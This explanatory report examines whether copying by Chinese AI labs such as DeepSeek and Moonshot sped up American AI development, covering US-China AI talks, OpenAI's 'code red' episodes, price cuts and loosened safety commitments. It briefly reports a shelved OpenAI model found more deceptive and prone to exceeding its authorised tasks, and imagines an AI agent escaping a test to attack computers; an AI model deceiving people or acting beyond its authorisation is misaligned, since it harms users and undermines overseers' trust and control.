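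Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and attacked American computers. A quick explanation from Beijing might keep Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel would be worth having even if one country were far ahead in AI, and neither would have to slow its AI development.

The administration did not want to give up much. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

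Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This exchange could be a first step towards a safety agreement, because governments can't promise to hold back dangerous models unless they agree on how to recognise them. But it wouldn't oblige either country to act on a bad result.

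After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The pledge extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. Bessent described it as separate from US-Chinese competition and said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong rules to control the technology. The headline's claim of an agreement goes further than his account of a shared interest without any terms.

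China's official summary of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left disputes over AI chips unresolved. China has repeatedly put off concessions, which analysts told AsiaOne preserves its bargaining power if Washington takes a harder line. Both governments have another reason to avoid a fight over distillation, because either could respond to new sanctions by ending the tariff truce.

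The talks produced limited cooperation on AI safety. The incident channel and the military pledge deal with dangers the two countries share, and China's rapid progress may have made Washington take those dangers more seriously. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an admission that China is a serious competitor. To the extent that copying helped China narrow the gap, it may have contributed to the talks. But neither government has said so, and no announced commitment makes one country's restraint depend on the other's.

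The United States and China still have no agreed rules on distillation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

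## Did being copied make developers move faster?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says R1 put the company on an emergency footing, but there is no public evidence that it released a model earlier as a result. After Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, partly because they were competing with each other. Both have also loosened safety commitments in ways that take competitors into account, but neither is known to have given copying as a reason.

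### OpenAI's "code red" after R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* also quotes him promising to "pull up some releases", meaning to release them earlier. No other leading developer has said as directly that a follower's success would change its schedule.

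Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but R1 had not changed the launch date. OpenAI (2025) had previewed o3-mini in December 2024. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said o3-mini would launch in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025).

OpenAI's later releases don't clearly show that he kept his promise either. In April Altman announced a "change of plans" in a post quoted by Willison. OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini "after all", and GPT-5 a few months later. Customers got two models that OpenAI had apparently not meant to sell separately, but had to wait until August for GPT-5. R1 may have influenced this decision, though Altman doesn't mention it in the quoted post.

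In December 2025, Altman told Kantrowitz in the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (2025) that OpenAI had declared a "code red", its term for an emergency response to a competitor, after the success of DeepSeek's R1. These responses usually last six to eight weeks, according to Okemwa's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, and Altman expected one or two a year for a long time. He compared them to the early response to a pandemic, when acting quickly does the most good.

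He also said that DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's "product offering strategy". This suggests that OpenAI changed its products more than it changed the pace of its research. Consistent with this, OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning during those weeks, as DeepSeek did.

OpenAI's next code red, in December 2025, is better evidence of hurry, but Google caused that one. After Google's Gemini 3 did well, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT. Fortune's *What OpenAI's code red will accomplish* (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said a big part of the effort was to improve the models faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within about two weeks. Training a model takes much longer than that, so the code red can only have affected the last stage of the work.

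Google had reacted the same way to ChatGPT three years earlier, according to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). These companies evidently hurry when a rival gets close, however it got there. Copying caused the first code red, over DeepSeek, only if DeepSeek needed OpenAI's outputs to get that close, which remains uncertain.

### Price cuts after Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced K3, an analyst quoted in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* expected it to "trigger some code red for some", but no developer has publicly declared one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good", said China was about four months behind and stressed America's advantage in computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. He did not announce a change of schedule.

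Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced K3. Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in eight days, and Axios had already listed it among the models in development. It was the company's fourth model in under two months, according to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*, so Anthropic was releasing models quickly before K3 appeared. Google was months late with Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was missing its performance targets, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports.

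Prices changed more clearly than release dates. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and that of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks.

In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026), the company credited its own efficiency and did not mention a Chinese competitor. Its largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, had rewritten some of the software that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments had also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and neither overlapped with the other, each token would cost OpenAI

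0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70

of what it had cost before, a saving of 30%. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but it had already made most of those when it set Luna's launch price. An 80% cut therefore probably also reduced OpenAI's profit on each token.

Competition is the most likely reason for accepting a lower profit, and some of it came from China. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that customers worried about costs were switching to cheaper Chinese models, including those of Moonshot and DeepSeek. But on 11 June, five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already considering price cuts and expected Anthropic to lower its prices. Both companies were preparing to go public. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China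 pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that Microsoft was also promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

OpenAI didn't change the standard price of Sol, its model that competed most directly with K3. It cut Luna's price the most, and Luna competes with cheap models such as DeepSeek's V4. The cut therefore looks more like a response to cheap Chinese models in general than to K3's sudden arrival at the frontier.

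Anthropic also had several reasons for lowering its prices. It sold Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 after customers complained that Fable 5 used too many tokens and ran up large bills, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). It had also planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but extended subscribers' access. On 12 July, before K3, Willison (2026) attributed the extension to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, again gave Sol as the main reason, with K3 contributing "maybe to a lesser extent".

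Cheaper models don't necessarily speed up development. Anthropic had planned to limit access to Fable 5 because it was short of computing power, and Willison wondered whether it would now have to reduce its training to serve subscribers. Not all prices fell, either. *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced an API price increase on 6 August, the same day OpenAI promised many users unlimited text chats with Luna.

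### Safety rules that depend on competitors

A developer can also race by doing less safety work. In April 2025, three months after R1, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first have to do the following:

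- confirm that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

One safety argument for this is that OpenAI's refusal to give dangerous help protects the public less if anyone can get that help from another company's model. But each company could use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism and quotes a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI.

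The clause doesn't name a competitor, so it could apply to DeepSeek, whose published weights let anyone remove a model's safeguards, or to an American company. OpenAI made the change shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the reviews may have started getting shorter before R1.

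K3 was a possible reason to use the clause. Moonshot published the weights, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw no explicit safeguards against misuse in biology or other fields. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* that the investor David Sacks argued American models should be willing to do any task K3 would do. Mowshowitz objected that safeguards strict enough to catch dangerous requests inevitably block some harmless ones.

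OpenAI would have had to announce any adjustment under the clause, and no such announcement is publicly known. OpenAI may have judged that K3 was not dangerous enough to justify one, since British and American testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It announced its findings about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month, so the timing might suggest that copying influenced the decision. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

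Anthropic's other statements suggest a broader concern. Amodei's remarks in January and the company's offer in June both made a pause conditional on competitors joining. Those competitors include Chinese followers, but the main ones are OpenAI and Google, which were closer to overtaking Anthropic in February. Anthropic would have had the same reason not to pause alone even if nobody had distilled Claude.

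### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite pressure from a close follower, OpenAI in September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

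News of the decision came on 28 September, two days before OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The delay also hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook its existing model in late October. OpenAI moved ahead again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, and said then that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since a model that exceeds its instructions could damage a customer's systems. The decision delayed GPT-6.1 Astra by weeks, and OpenAI kept developing new models in the meantime. But if fear of being copied had outweighed every other concern, OpenAI would probably have released Astra on time.

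### Was development already speeding up?

Leading models began improving faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. If R1 had made the leading developers much faster, the speedup should have come some months after January 2025. R1 can't have started the faster pace, though it might have helped to keep it up.

Computing power doesn't show a jump after R1 either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, before R1. The amounts are now far larger, though, and in April Epoch AI described the American data-centre build-out as bigger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. When Altman said after R1's release that computing power mattered "more than ever", he was defending a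 strategy OpenAI was already following.

The use of AI in AI research now better explains some of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing". By November the evaluation group METR had examined internal data from Anthropic and found a much larger effect. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

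Anthropic would benefit from using AI in its research even if no other developers were following it. Competition may have given it more reason to do so, but METR's finding doesn't measure that. Concern about leakage did limit what the public could learn, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

### Does copying discourage investment?

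Copying could also slow development by making frontier research less profitable. After K3's release, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". cloudmagazin (2026) explains that he was distinguishing how quickly people adopt AI from how quickly the frontier advances. Free models help more people use AI, but if a free model soon matches each new frontier model, investors have less reason to spend billions on developing the next frontier model.

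Nathan Lambert agrees, and his essay *Kimi K3* describes two ways the slowdown could happen. Price competition leaves the leaders with less profit to reinvest, and investors who expect lower profits provide less money. Unlike Ball, he welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. The Decoder notes that Ball's employer sells closed models and has an interest in the argument.

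In October 2022, Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a free model about as capable as GPT-3. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit (Willison, 2026). Well before Chinese open models threatened OpenAI, Altman already believed that free models could deter investment.

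The size of the effect depends on costs that Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* separates. Research costs the same however much a company sells, while the cost of running a model grows with use. Suppose a leader sells 30 billion units of AI service a year and spends $10 billion on research. A cheaper follower then forces it to cut its price by 40%, about the discount K3 offered compared with Claude Opus 4.8:

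| Situation | Price per unit | Running cost per unit | Profit before research | Profit after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the follower arrives | $1.00 | $0.50 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Price falls 40% | $0.60 | $0.50 | $3 billion | −$7 billion |
| Price falls 40%, sales double | $0.60 | $0.50 | $6 billion | −$4 billion |
| Price and running cost fall 40% | $0.60 | $0.30 | $9 billion | −$1 billion |
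| Price and running cost fall 40%, sales double | $0.60 | $0.30 | $18 billion | $8 billion |

Altman is betting on something like the last row. He said OpenAI would have so much usage that it wouldn't need high profit margins to pay for training, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). In the example, doubling sales covers the research only if running costs also fall. If running costs stay the same, sales have to more than triple.

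### How investors reacted

Investors have feared this effect twice. Technology shares fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1, partly because the company seemed to need far fewer chips. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, according to MarketWatch. A sell-off was already under way, so K3 can't have caused the whole fall.

After R1, the largest technology companies increased their AI investments rather than cutting them, and in July 2026 Morgan Stanley thought they could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. The Decoder suggests that more efficient models can increase total demand for computing power because people find more uses for them. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, had this effect after R1.

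*Moonshot's Red Queen* reports the investor Gavin Baker's view that, after K3, more of the gains from AI might go to hardware companies rather than AI developers. Spending on data centres could then keep rising even if OpenAI and Anthropic earned less from each new model, so a rise in total investment doesn't prove that frontier research is still as profitable.

Before K3, analysts disagreed about whether Anthropic could protect its lead. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said the alleged copying might make Anthropic look strategically important, but he thought doubts about its future profits would matter more. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook was less worried. He compared Claude to a new car and its imitations to used ones, and said large American companies did not yet trust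 Chinese models.

Many customers are willing to use the imitations. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. But usage on OpenRouter overstates open models' share of the whole market, because most Claude users probably don't go through it.

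The remaining 5% could still pay for a lot of research if it includes the most valuable work. During the July price war, Anthropic kept premium prices for its best models and bet that developers would pay more for safety and precision. If they do, a company can make money from a lead of even a few months, and it has a reason to release a better model quickly once a rival matches its current one.
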